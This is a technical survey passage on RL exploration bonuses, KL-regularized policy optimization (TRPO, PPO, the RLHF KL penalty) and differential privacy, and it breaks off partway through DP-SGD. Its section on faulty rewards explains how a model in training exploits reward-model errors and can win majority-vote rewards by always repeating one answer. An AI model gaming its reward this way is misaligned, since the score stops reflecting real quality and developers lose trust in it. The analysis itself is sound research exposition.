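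Companies without a bandit can also use off-policy evaluation, because an ordinary A/B test assigns options at random with known probabilities, as IPS requires. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses data from such tests to estimate, before deployment, whether a contextual bandit would do better than the fixed design.

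## Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning, from theorems about small MDPs to Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a program (often called an agent) learns from rewards how to act in a Markov decision process, where each action affects both the reward and which states come next. To try something new, the agent may first have to make a long series of correct moves. A news site choosing which article to show doesn't have this problem, because the next visitor arrives even if the site showed the last one the wrong article.

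Suppose a corridor has 20 positions with two buttons at each. One button, left or right depending on the position, moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Only the last forward move earns a reward. An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the reward about once in a million (2^20) attempts. An agent that remembers what each button did and never repeats a wrong press needs at most 21 attempts and 230 moves. With 40 positions, the maximum rises to 860 moves, while random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Epsilon-greedy does no better than random play here, because it has no basis for preferring either button before the first reward.

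### What a PAC-MDP guarantee covers

Sham Kakade defined efficient exploration in 2003, and researchers call algorithms that meet his definition PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". The definition limits the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the highest that any policy could achieve from the same state. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number must be at most a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

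Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the definition does not restrict when the poor steps occur, so an agent may reach a new part of its environment after a million steps and have to start learning again. The definition also compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has fallen off a cliff therefore meets the standard if it does as well as possible from the bottom.

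### E3 and R-MAX

Michael Kearns, who had asked the boosting question with Valiant, announced the first algorithm with a polynomial bound for general MDPs in 1998, together with Satinder Singh. The full account is by Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), works as follows:

1. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
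2. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the results accurately, it marks the state as known.
3. It builds a model of the known states, with one extra state that stands for everything else.
4. In this model it computes two plans for the next T steps, one with the highest reward and one with the highest chance of reaching the extra state. It follows the first plan if its reward is close to the best possible, and otherwise the second.

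In the proof, if the best policy for the real environment earns nearly all of its reward within the known states, the first plan earns almost as much. Otherwise, more than some amount α of its reward comes from paths that leave the known states. No path can earn more than some maximum G in T steps, so these paths have a total probability of at least α/G, and the second plan leaves the known states with at least that probability. Each time it does, the agent learns something about an unfamiliar state. Every state becomes known after a limited number of visits, so exploration cannot go on forever.

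*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses a single plan for both exploring and earning reward. Its model initially assumes that every action leads to a fictitious state that gives the highest possible reward forever. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, the observed results replace this assumption. The agent always follows the best plan in its model, which either earns a near-optimal reward or leads it to an action it has not tried enough.

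Upper confidence bounds use the same optimism. Programmers already used it in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, for example, had added an exploration bonus to his program Dyna in 1990. Brafman and Tennenholtz presented their theorem as a formal justification for what textbooks had treated as a useful trick.

Under the theorem, "often enough" means at least (4NT × R/ε)³ tries of each action, where N is the number of states, R is the highest reward and T is the time the best policy needs to get close to its long-run average. The best policy in the corridor earns 0.05 per move on average. For an error ε of 0.01, the formula requires more than four quadrillion tries of every button, although one is enough because nothing in the corridor is random. Random play reaches the end after about two million moves on average. Rao and Whiteson report that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because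 it explores each state randomly until it has learned that state's parameters with confidence.

### The bonus in MBIE-EB

Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) uses its data from the first try. It gives action a in state s the value

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a).

R̂ is the average reward so far, T̂ is the share of tries that led to each next state s′, and n(s,a) is the number of times action a has been tried in state s. Without the last term, this is the standard equation for the value of an action. The last term is the bonus, which shrinks like 1/√n, as UCB1's does.

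The bonus also affects earlier decisions, because the value of each action includes the value of the states it leads to. At the start of the corridor, with γ = 0.99, a bonus for an untried button at the last position still counts for 83 percent of its size, so the agent walks the whole corridor to press that button.

Strehl and Littman proved that if β is large enough, the values are very unlikely ever to be too low, and the algorithm is PAC-MDP. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of poor steps is at most of order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). The theorem requires the program to ignore further results of an action after a fixed number of tries, but in their experiments the algorithm did better without this limit. The required β is also large. For the corridor, where no reward exceeds 1, it is about 267 with γ = 0.99, 95 percent confidence and at most 1,000 recorded tries per button.

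### Why the proofs need a small table of states

All three algorithms keep a table with an entry for every state and action, and their proofs require the agent to recognize a state it has visited before. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which it takes at least order (SA/ε²) × ln(S/δ) poor steps, so in the worst case the number of poor steps must grow with the number of states. They added that such bounds can be too conservative for practical problems.

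An Atari 2600 screen has 210 × 160 pixels, each with one of 128 values, so the number of possible screens has more than 70,000 digits. Few of these occur in any game, but an agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice. Almost every visit count is therefore zero, so the bonus is the same almost everywhere.

One way to handle a large number of states is to assume that similar states behave alike. Kakade, Kearns and Langford extended E3 to environments with a natural measure of distance between states. The learning time depends on how many small regions it takes to cover the environment, not on the number of states. However, nobody had such a measure for Atari screens, where a few pixels can show whether the player holds a key.

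### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, kept the bonus and replaced the count. They trained a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is given those seen so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen after training on it once more. If the model simply counted, with N earlier sightings among n screens, then

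ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Bellemare and colleagues treated N and n as unknowns. The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives N(ρ′ − ρ)/ρ = 1 − ρ′, and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

They called this number the pseudo-count. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.9. If it rises only to 0.021, the model changed little, and the pseudo-count is 19.6. A screen that has not appeared before can have a high pseudo-count if it resembles common ones.

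The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen and 0.005 after 100 sightings. The constant 0.05 came from trying several values. For the corridor, the theorem requires a β more than 5,000 times as large.

For a model that keeps exact counts, the pseudo-count equals the real count and the older theorems apply. Bellemare and colleagues expected similar results to hold for other models but did not prove any. In a test on the game Freeway, pseudo-counts on average grew linearly with real counts but were only a fraction of their size, and the fraction varied between screens. The MBIE-EB theorem therefore inspired the Atari bonus but did not guarantee its performance. Theory did inform the choice of exponent, because J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had proved in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can make an algorithm PAC-MDP.

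The theory also requires the density model's learning rate to fall over time, roughly like 1/n, for pseudo-counts to match real counts. Neural networks train badly when the rate falls that fast, so *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used one as its density model, kept the learning rate constant and reduced the bonus directly as training went on.

### Hashing and random network distillation

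In 2017 Haoran Tang and colleagues replaced the density model with a hash function, which turns each screen into a short code, and counted how often each code appeared. A code of 16 binary digits has only 65,536 possible values, so similar screens often share one. The bonus is again proportional to 1/√n, where n is now the code's count. The method works well if the code reflects what matters in the game. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored little unless the researchers built the code from the game's internal memory.

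Burda, Edwards and colleagues did without counts in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to predict the first's output on the screens the agent sees, and its prediction error is the bonus. The error is small for screens like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones.

Earlier "curiosity" methods rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, so an agent could get stuck in front of a television showing random static, which is always unpredictable. RND avoids this problem because its first network always gives the same output for the same screen. But no theorem establishes how fast RND's bonus should shrink. Burda and colleagues rescaled it during training to keep its typical size constant, whereas the bonus in MBIE-EB shrinks toward zero.

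### Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull before reaching the first key and scoring any points. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts, an agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points after 100 million. RND averaged about 8,200 points after some two billion frames and occasionally completed the first level. The same learning method without the bonus averaged about 2,500, and an average human player scores about 4,750.

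The evidence from other games is much weaker. Bellemare and colleagues added their bonus to A3C, another learning method, on 60 Atari games. With the bonus, A3C failed to score at least 50 percent more than random play on 10 games instead of 15, but its median score rose only slightly.

In 2020 Adrien Ali Taïga, Bellemare and colleagues published a stricter comparison. They added several bonuses, including pseudo-counts and RND, to the same agent, Rainbow, to rule out the effects of other design differences. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gain over epsilon-greedy on the other games that are hard to explore, even with five times as much training. On easy games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than epsilon-greedy. The researchers concluded that much of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge may have come from changes to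 the agents' design, and that good results on one game had hidden how slow progress was.

Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues, scored more than 43,000 on Montezuma's Revenge without a bonus. It stores the positions it has reached, restores the game to one of them, favoring those it has seen rarely, and plays at random from there. In the corridor, an agent that always returned to the furthest position reached would need only about 40 random moves on average. Go-Explore then trains a network to reproduce its best runs reliably. Most physical systems can't be restored to a saved position, so a later version learns to return there through its own moves.

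Exploration bonuses contributed to the success of DeepMind's Agent57, which in 2020 became the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. RND supplied part of its bonus, and a bandit algorithm based on upper confidence bounds set the bonus's weight, which let the agent explore less in games that did not need much exploration.

### Training language models

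Since 2025, researchers have tried count-like bonuses when training language models to solve math and programming problems. *Count Counts* (2025) argues that exploration matters there because the reward often comes only after a long chain of reasoning. Plain counts are useless because a model almost never writes the same long answer twice.

*Count Counts* estimates counts with coin flips, a method Sam Lobel and colleagues published in 2023. Each time the program reaches a state, it flips a coin, scores the result as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the score. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n scores, whose square has an expected value of 1/n. The network's squared output therefore estimates one over the count, and similar states get similar estimates. *Count Counts* reports better results on reasoning tasks with a bonus based on this estimate than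 without it. According to *CDE* (2025), Bai and colleagues had used a similar module to train a model on human preferences.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids extra networks. It represents each answer as a vector x of the model's internal activations and uses a bonus based on xᵀA⁻¹x, the expression under the square root in LinUCB. If x only recorded which of several states the agent was in, this expression would equal 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits to that state, so it generalizes the count. The bonus has strong guarantees when rewards depend linearly on x, but nobody has shown that they do for language models. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, a model trained with this bonus solved about as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the same model with standard training did with 256.

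*CDE* bases its bonus on the model's uncertainty and reports a gain of about three points on AIME. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites UCB1's logarithmic regret as the theoretical foundation for a method that encourages longer reasoning. That theorem concerns repeated choices among a few options with fixed average rewards, so it offers little support for the method. All of these results come from the methods' own developers. DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularized this kind of training in January 2025, learned to reason without an exploration bonus.

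## KL-regularized policy optimization, from an improvement theorem to language model training

KL-regularized policy optimization limits how far an agent's policy moves as it learns, by penalizing or capping its KL divergence from a reference policy. For games and robots, the reference is usually the agent's own policy from the previous round, and a theorem from 2002 explains why small moves are safe. For chatbots, the reference is usually a fixed language model, and the limit is meant to keep the new model from exploiting errors in its reward.

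### Conservative policy iteration

An agent can try to improve its policy by estimating the value of every action and switching to the action with the highest estimate in each state. This never lowers performance if the values are exact, but it can if they are only estimates. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) cites a bound on how much performance can drop. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and performance, measured as average reward per step, lies between 0 and 1. If the value estimates are off by at most 0.01, the bound on the drop is 1.98, which is larger than the entire range of possible performance.

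Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, moves only a small part of the way. If π is the current policy and π′ is a policy that looks better, the new policy is

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

so at each step it takes an action from π′ with probability α.

The proof uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average from the same state. The gain from a new policy is exactly the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages for the actions that the new policy takes. This sum runs over the states that the new policy visits, but the agent has data only on the states that the old one visits. Until the new policy first takes an action from π′, it visits the same states as the old one, so the agent can correctly predict the effect of that first departure from the old data. Errors arise only from later departures. The chance of one departure is proportional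 to α, and the chance of two is proportional to α², so for small α the predicted gain outweighs the possible error.

If 𝔸 is the average advantage of π′ in the states that the old policy visits, and R is the highest reward, then

gain ≥ α/(1 − γ) × (𝔸 − 2αR/(1 − γ)).

The best choice is α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R), which guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/(8R). With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy takes one action in 4,000 from π′ and gains at least 0.00125.

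The theorem also allows for estimation errors that are small on average over states. But it assumes the agent can restart from states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. The quality of the final policy depends on whether these starting points cover the states a good policy would visit.

### The bound behind TRPO

A mixture of policies is awkward for neural networks, because the agent would have to keep every earlier network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the theorem to any change of policy. Their bound is

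new reward ≥ predicted reward − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Reward now means the discounted total, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The prediction assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. If the policy does not change, both sides are equal, so any update that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true reward.

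With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient C is 39,600. A sharper inequality between KL divergence and differences in probability would halve it. Suppose every state has two actions, one with an advantage of 1 and the other −1, and the policy picks each half the time. Raising the better action's probability to 0.5 + d adds 200d to the predicted reward, because the discount weights over all steps sum to 100. The KL divergence is about 2d², so the penalty is 79,200d². The right-hand side is highest at d = 0.00126, which raises the probability from 50 to 50.13 percent.

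Schulman and colleagues therefore made several substitutions to get a practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

| The theorem uses | TRPO uses | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty with coefficient C | A limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence | The possible error can exceed the predicted gain, so improvement no longer follows |
| The largest divergence in any state | The average over visited states | The policy can change completely in a rare state |
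| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled runs | A harmful action can look good by chance |

In the example with two actions, a limit of 0.01 lets the better action's probability rise to 57 percent in one update. The predicted gain is then 14, but the theorem's penalty is 396. Since no advantage is below −1, the true loss cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information about a step of this size.

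The average can also be small when the policy changes greatly in a rare state. If a state accounts for one visit in 1,000, its divergence can be 10 while the average stays at 0.01. The probability of an action the old policy always took there could fall to 0.005 percent, which matters if the state is the edge of a cliff.

Later theory recovered part of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that if the average divergence is at most δ, the loss is at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 1,400, still far above the largest possible loss of 100. Lowering the bound to 1 would require a δ of about 5 in a billion.

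TRPO nevertheless worked well. Simulated robots trained with it learned to swim, hop and walk, while those trained with an older method that used a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the limit on the largest divergence only on a small problem, balancing a pole on a cart. Learning was somewhat slower with that limit than with the limit on the average, and they concluded that the two had similar effects.

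### PPO and its implementation details

TRPO's updates are complicated to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the KL limit with a rule that ordinary optimizers such as Adam can handle. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A its estimated advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes the average of

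min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is now a setting, usually 0.2. If an action with positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, the objective rewards raising it to 0.6 but no further. The clipped objective never exceeds TRPO's prediction, but it is not a lower bound on the true reward, so no improvement theorem comes with it.

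"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result on each task as 1. At their best settings, clipping scored 0.82, an adjustable KL penalty 0.74 and a fixed KL penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39. The fixed penalties used coefficients from 0.3 to 10, while the improvement theorem's coefficient would be 396 for a largest advantage of 1, after rescaling to match PPO's objective, which averages over steps instead of adding them up.

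PPO became the standard method, and many people attributed its advantage over TRPO to clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine other changes in a widely used PPO implementation that the PPO paper barely described or omitted. These included rescaling rewards, normalizing observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They ran both algorithms with and without such changes, training at least 80 agents for each average.

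| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three robots. Without the additions, PPO trailed by 56 points on the first robot and led by 99 and 88 on the other two, so most of its advantage came from the additions. TRPO with the additions beat PPO on the humanoid. This comparison slightly favors the modified versions, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for them but kept PPO's standard one.

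Clipping also does not keep the ratio r within the clipping range. At the start of each update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large it is. Once a ratio has left the range in the direction that the advantage favors, that example's gradient is zero, so it does not push the ratio back. The largest ratios in Engstrom and colleagues' runs regularly exceeded the limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that the KL divergence can grow without bound under clipping, and adds a penalty that applies only when the policy has moved too far.

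*Mirror Learning* (2022) describes PPO as violating the core principles of the theory that motivated it, in both the KL divergence and the probability ratios between successive policies. The evidence on KL divergence is less clear, since Engstrom and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO kept it small on the humanoid task. Either way, the guarantee of the 2002 theorem that inspired PPO does not apply to it.

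### Mirror descent

TRPO later received a different justification. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes*, studied an idealized version with exact advantages and a KL penalty of weight 1/η averaged over states. They showed that its update has a simple closed form:

π_new(a|s) is proportional to π_old(a|s) × e^(η × A(s,a)).

This is Hedge run separately in every state, with a weight on each action. Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour had bounded the regret of such an algorithm in 2009. Neu and colleagues concluded that exact TRPO converges to the best policy. Guaranteed improvement alone does not imply this, because the improvements can shrink so fast that performance levels off below that of the best policy.

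In the example with advantages of 1 and −1, an η of 0.1 raises the probability of the better action from 50 to 55 percent after one update and to 88 percent after ten.

The update is a form of mirror descent, which optimizes a linear approximation of the objective with a penalty for distance from the current point. TRPO measures this distance by KL divergence, where gradient descent uses Euclidean distance. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) generalizes this view to a large class of penalties and analyzes how errors accumulate across updates. Its theory includes TRPO, or a close variant, as a special case.

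Neu and colleagues' result assumes exact advantages, and they state that their work gives no statistical reason to use KL penalties when the agent must learn its environment from samples. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) proved convergence with estimated advantages in *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces*, for rewards that include a bonus for randomness in the policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no existing version of conservative policy iteration with function approximation, such as a neural network, keeps the guarantee of improvement at every step.

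### The penalty toward a reference model

In 2022 OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with high scores. The reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a second kind of KL penalty and maximize

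average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Unlike TRPO's penalty, it does not change its reference after every update, and it remains part of the objective however slowly the model moves.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all answers y of

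π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739, which add up to 1.639, so the new probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The second answer's probability would be 0.12 with β = 5 and 0.9996 with β = 0.1.

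In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford solved this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. They replaced the reward model's score with this expression and trained the language model directly on the human comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimization, needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO.

In ordinary training, a program cannot list all possible answers to calculate Z, so it samples answers and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, spreads the penalty over the tokens. The penalty for each token is about β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models. Training may stop far from π*, so the formula describes the goal but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

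### Faulty rewards

Even the exact optimum can be a bad policy if the reward is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the KL penalty rules out an answer only if the reference model gives it a probability of zero, whereas language models give almost every answer a tiny positive probability. Suppose one bad answer has a reference probability of one in ten billion, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1 and every other answer 0. The optimal policy then gives the bad answer a probability of 4.6 percent at β = 0.05 and 88 percent at β = 0.04.

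Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the effect of the penalty in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of expensive human judgments, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. With a KL penalty, the language model reached a higher small-model score at a given distance from its starting point, but the large model's score at that distance did not measurably improve. The penalty thus worked much like stopping the training early, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

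In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the reference model. Answers with errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million, and their errors average 2,000. A policy that raises this probability to 0.01 increases the average measured reward by about 20, yet has a KL divergence of only 0.08. With errors above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of only 0.00015. The other answers stay the same, so the model is no more useful than before. In the closed form, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain requires a divergence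 of at least 200.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that with light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. The proof assumes that errors are independent of an answer's true quality, which may not hold. Gao and colleagues' falling scores show that real training can go wrong. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but future reward sources may not. Quantilizers, which cap the factor by which any answer's probability can rise, avoid KL divergence's particular weakness to heavy tails.

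Rewards of 0 or 1 can also cause trouble. Some developers train without known answers by rewarding the model's most common answer across several attempts at a question. The model can then earn full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a penalty summed over tokens favors this shortcut, because changing a few answer tokens incurs a smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. Raising a one-token answer from 10 percent probability to near certainty incurs a penalty of only about 1.4 on the paper's measure, however long the reasoning before it.

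### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Many reasoning models train on problems whose answers a program can check, which avoids some of the errors of a learned reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It scores each answer against other answers to the same question, and it originally included a KL penalty toward a reference model. In March 2025 ByteDance and its collaborators dropped the penalty in their variant, DAPO, because they expected a model that learns long reasoning to move far from its starting point.

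Other developers kept the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for removing it often applies to models without supervised fine-tuning, and that for other models the penalty makes training more stable and keeps answers varied. But as the model moved away from its reference, the penalty came to dominate the objective and learning slowed, so the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, does the same to keep the model from suddenly learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason.

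The penalty limits how far the policy can move only while the reference stays fixed. In the example with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum gives the second answer 45 percent. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum gives it 86 percent and the one after that 98 percent. This is mirror descent again, and with enough replacements the model moves nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. That is desirable if the reward is correct, but if the reward is faulty, the penalty only delays the model's exploitation of it.

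Few papers directly compare training with and without the KL penalty. *APO* (2025) did so for a model that handles images and text. Without the penalty, the model improved faster at first on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, but its score later declined while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model also did better on general benchmarks, which suggests that it lost less of its earlier ability. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty to prevent garbled language, lost formatting and "exploitative outputs".

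TRPO's bound is also still in use. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it for models trained on checkable answers and swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence; the guarantee still holds. It then replaces the largest divergence over all prompts with the average over a batch, as TRPO did with states in 2015.

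## Differential privacy, from a definition to DP-SGD and the 2020 US Census

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a program publishes. Organizations use it to release statistics and to train models on personal records. A differentially private program is useful only if its privacy theorem holds, because otherwise it just adds errors to the data. Thompson sampling, by contrast, still gets clicks when its regret theorem does not apply.

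### The definition

Differential privacy came from cryptography and database theory. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct nearly all of it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a standard of privacy protection that, as in cryptography, has to hold whatever the attacker already knows.

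Take two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomized program A has privacy loss ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) in S].

The privacy loss ε, which is unrelated to the error ε of PAC learning, limits the largest ratio between two probabilities. The KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of this ratio, so a rare output can have a very large ratio without raising the average much. According to *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), comparing the two probabilities approximates the effect of letting each individual opt out.

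Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium, but it would have done so even if he had not taken part in the study.

### Randomized response and added noise

In 1965, long before the definition, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a private method called randomized response for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a common version, each person flips a coin before answering whether he has evaded tax. On heads he tells the truth. On tails he flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Overall, he gives the true answer three times in four.

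An evader therefore says yes with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. A yes is three times as likely from the evader, and a no is three times as likely from the honest taxpayer. Each person's answer is independent of everyone else's, so changing one person from honest to evader, or the reverse, changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of 3. The privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. An investigator who thought a taxpayer was equally likely to be honest or an evader would be 75 percent sure he was an evader after hearing yes.

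The survey still gives a useful estimate of the number of evaders. Among 10,000 people, about 2,500 would say yes if nobody had evaded tax, and each evader raises the expected number of yeses by half. If 3,500 say yes, the estimate is 2,000 evaders, with a typical error of about 87.

If people trust whoever collects the data, much less noise gives the same privacy. Dwork and her co-authors showed that the collector can count the true answers and add one random number x with density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Changing one record moves the count by at most 1, so the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With the same privacy loss of ln 3, the typical error is about 1.3 people instead of 87.

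### Composition

Privacy losses add up across releases. If a first release has loss ε₁ and a second has loss ε₂, the probability ratio for both together is at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, so the total loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Someone who answers the tax question ten times, with new coin flips each time, has a total loss of 10 × ln 3, or about 11, and the ratio can reach 3^10, or 59,049.

Adding up the losses from many small releases gives too pessimistic a bound. Some outputs are evidence that a person's record is present and others are evidence that it is absent, so they partly cancel. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this cancellation in 2010 to prove a tighter bound. For 10,000 releases with a loss of 0.01 each, addition gives 100, while their theorem gives 5.8. The theorem requires a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number δ, here one in 100,000, to the right-hand side of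 the inequality. This number should be well below one divided by the number of records, since otherwise a program could publish a few people's complete records and still satisfy the definition.

Further calculation on a private output costs nothing, as long as it does not use the raw data again.

### Private learning

Shiva Kasiviswanathan, Homin Lee, Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Smith brought differential privacy into learning theory in 2008 with *What Can We Learn Privately?* They proved that a differentially private learner can learn every finite class of rules that a PAC learner can, if computing time doesn't matter.

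Their learner picks a rule at random, weighting each one by e^(−εk/2), where k is the number of examples the rule gets wrong. In the parcel depot of the first section, the correct conjunction makes no mistakes and has weight 1. A rule with more than 5 percent error usually has a tiny weight once there are enough parcels. Repeating the earlier proof with these weights divides the old sample size by 1 − e^(−ε/2). With a privacy loss of 1 for each parcel, the depot needs 1,351 parcels instead of 532, and with a loss of 0.1 it needs 10,899.

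Infinite classes can be much harder to learn privately. Rules that label a number positive if it exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1, so an ordinary learner needs few examples. In 2019 Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved that no private learner can learn thresholds on an infinite line from a finite number of examples. The next year Mark Bun, Livni and Moran showed that the privately learnable classes are exactly those for which an online learner can make a bounded number of mistakes, even when an adversary chooses the examples.

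### DP-SGD

These results did not help engineers train neural networks, where one unusual example can have a very large gradient and so move the weights a long way. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google solved this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Their algorithm, DP-SGD, changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. It builds each batch by including every training example with a small probability q, independently of the others.
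2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. Engineers call this clipping.
3. It adds the gradients together, then adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and takes a step.
5. An accountant, a program that tracks privacy loss, adds the step to the running total.

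After clipping, no example can change the gradient sum by more than C, so noise of a known size can hide whether any one example was included. The raw data affect training only through this noisy sum, so any gradient-based optimizer, including AdaGrad and Adam, can use the sum with the same privacy loss.

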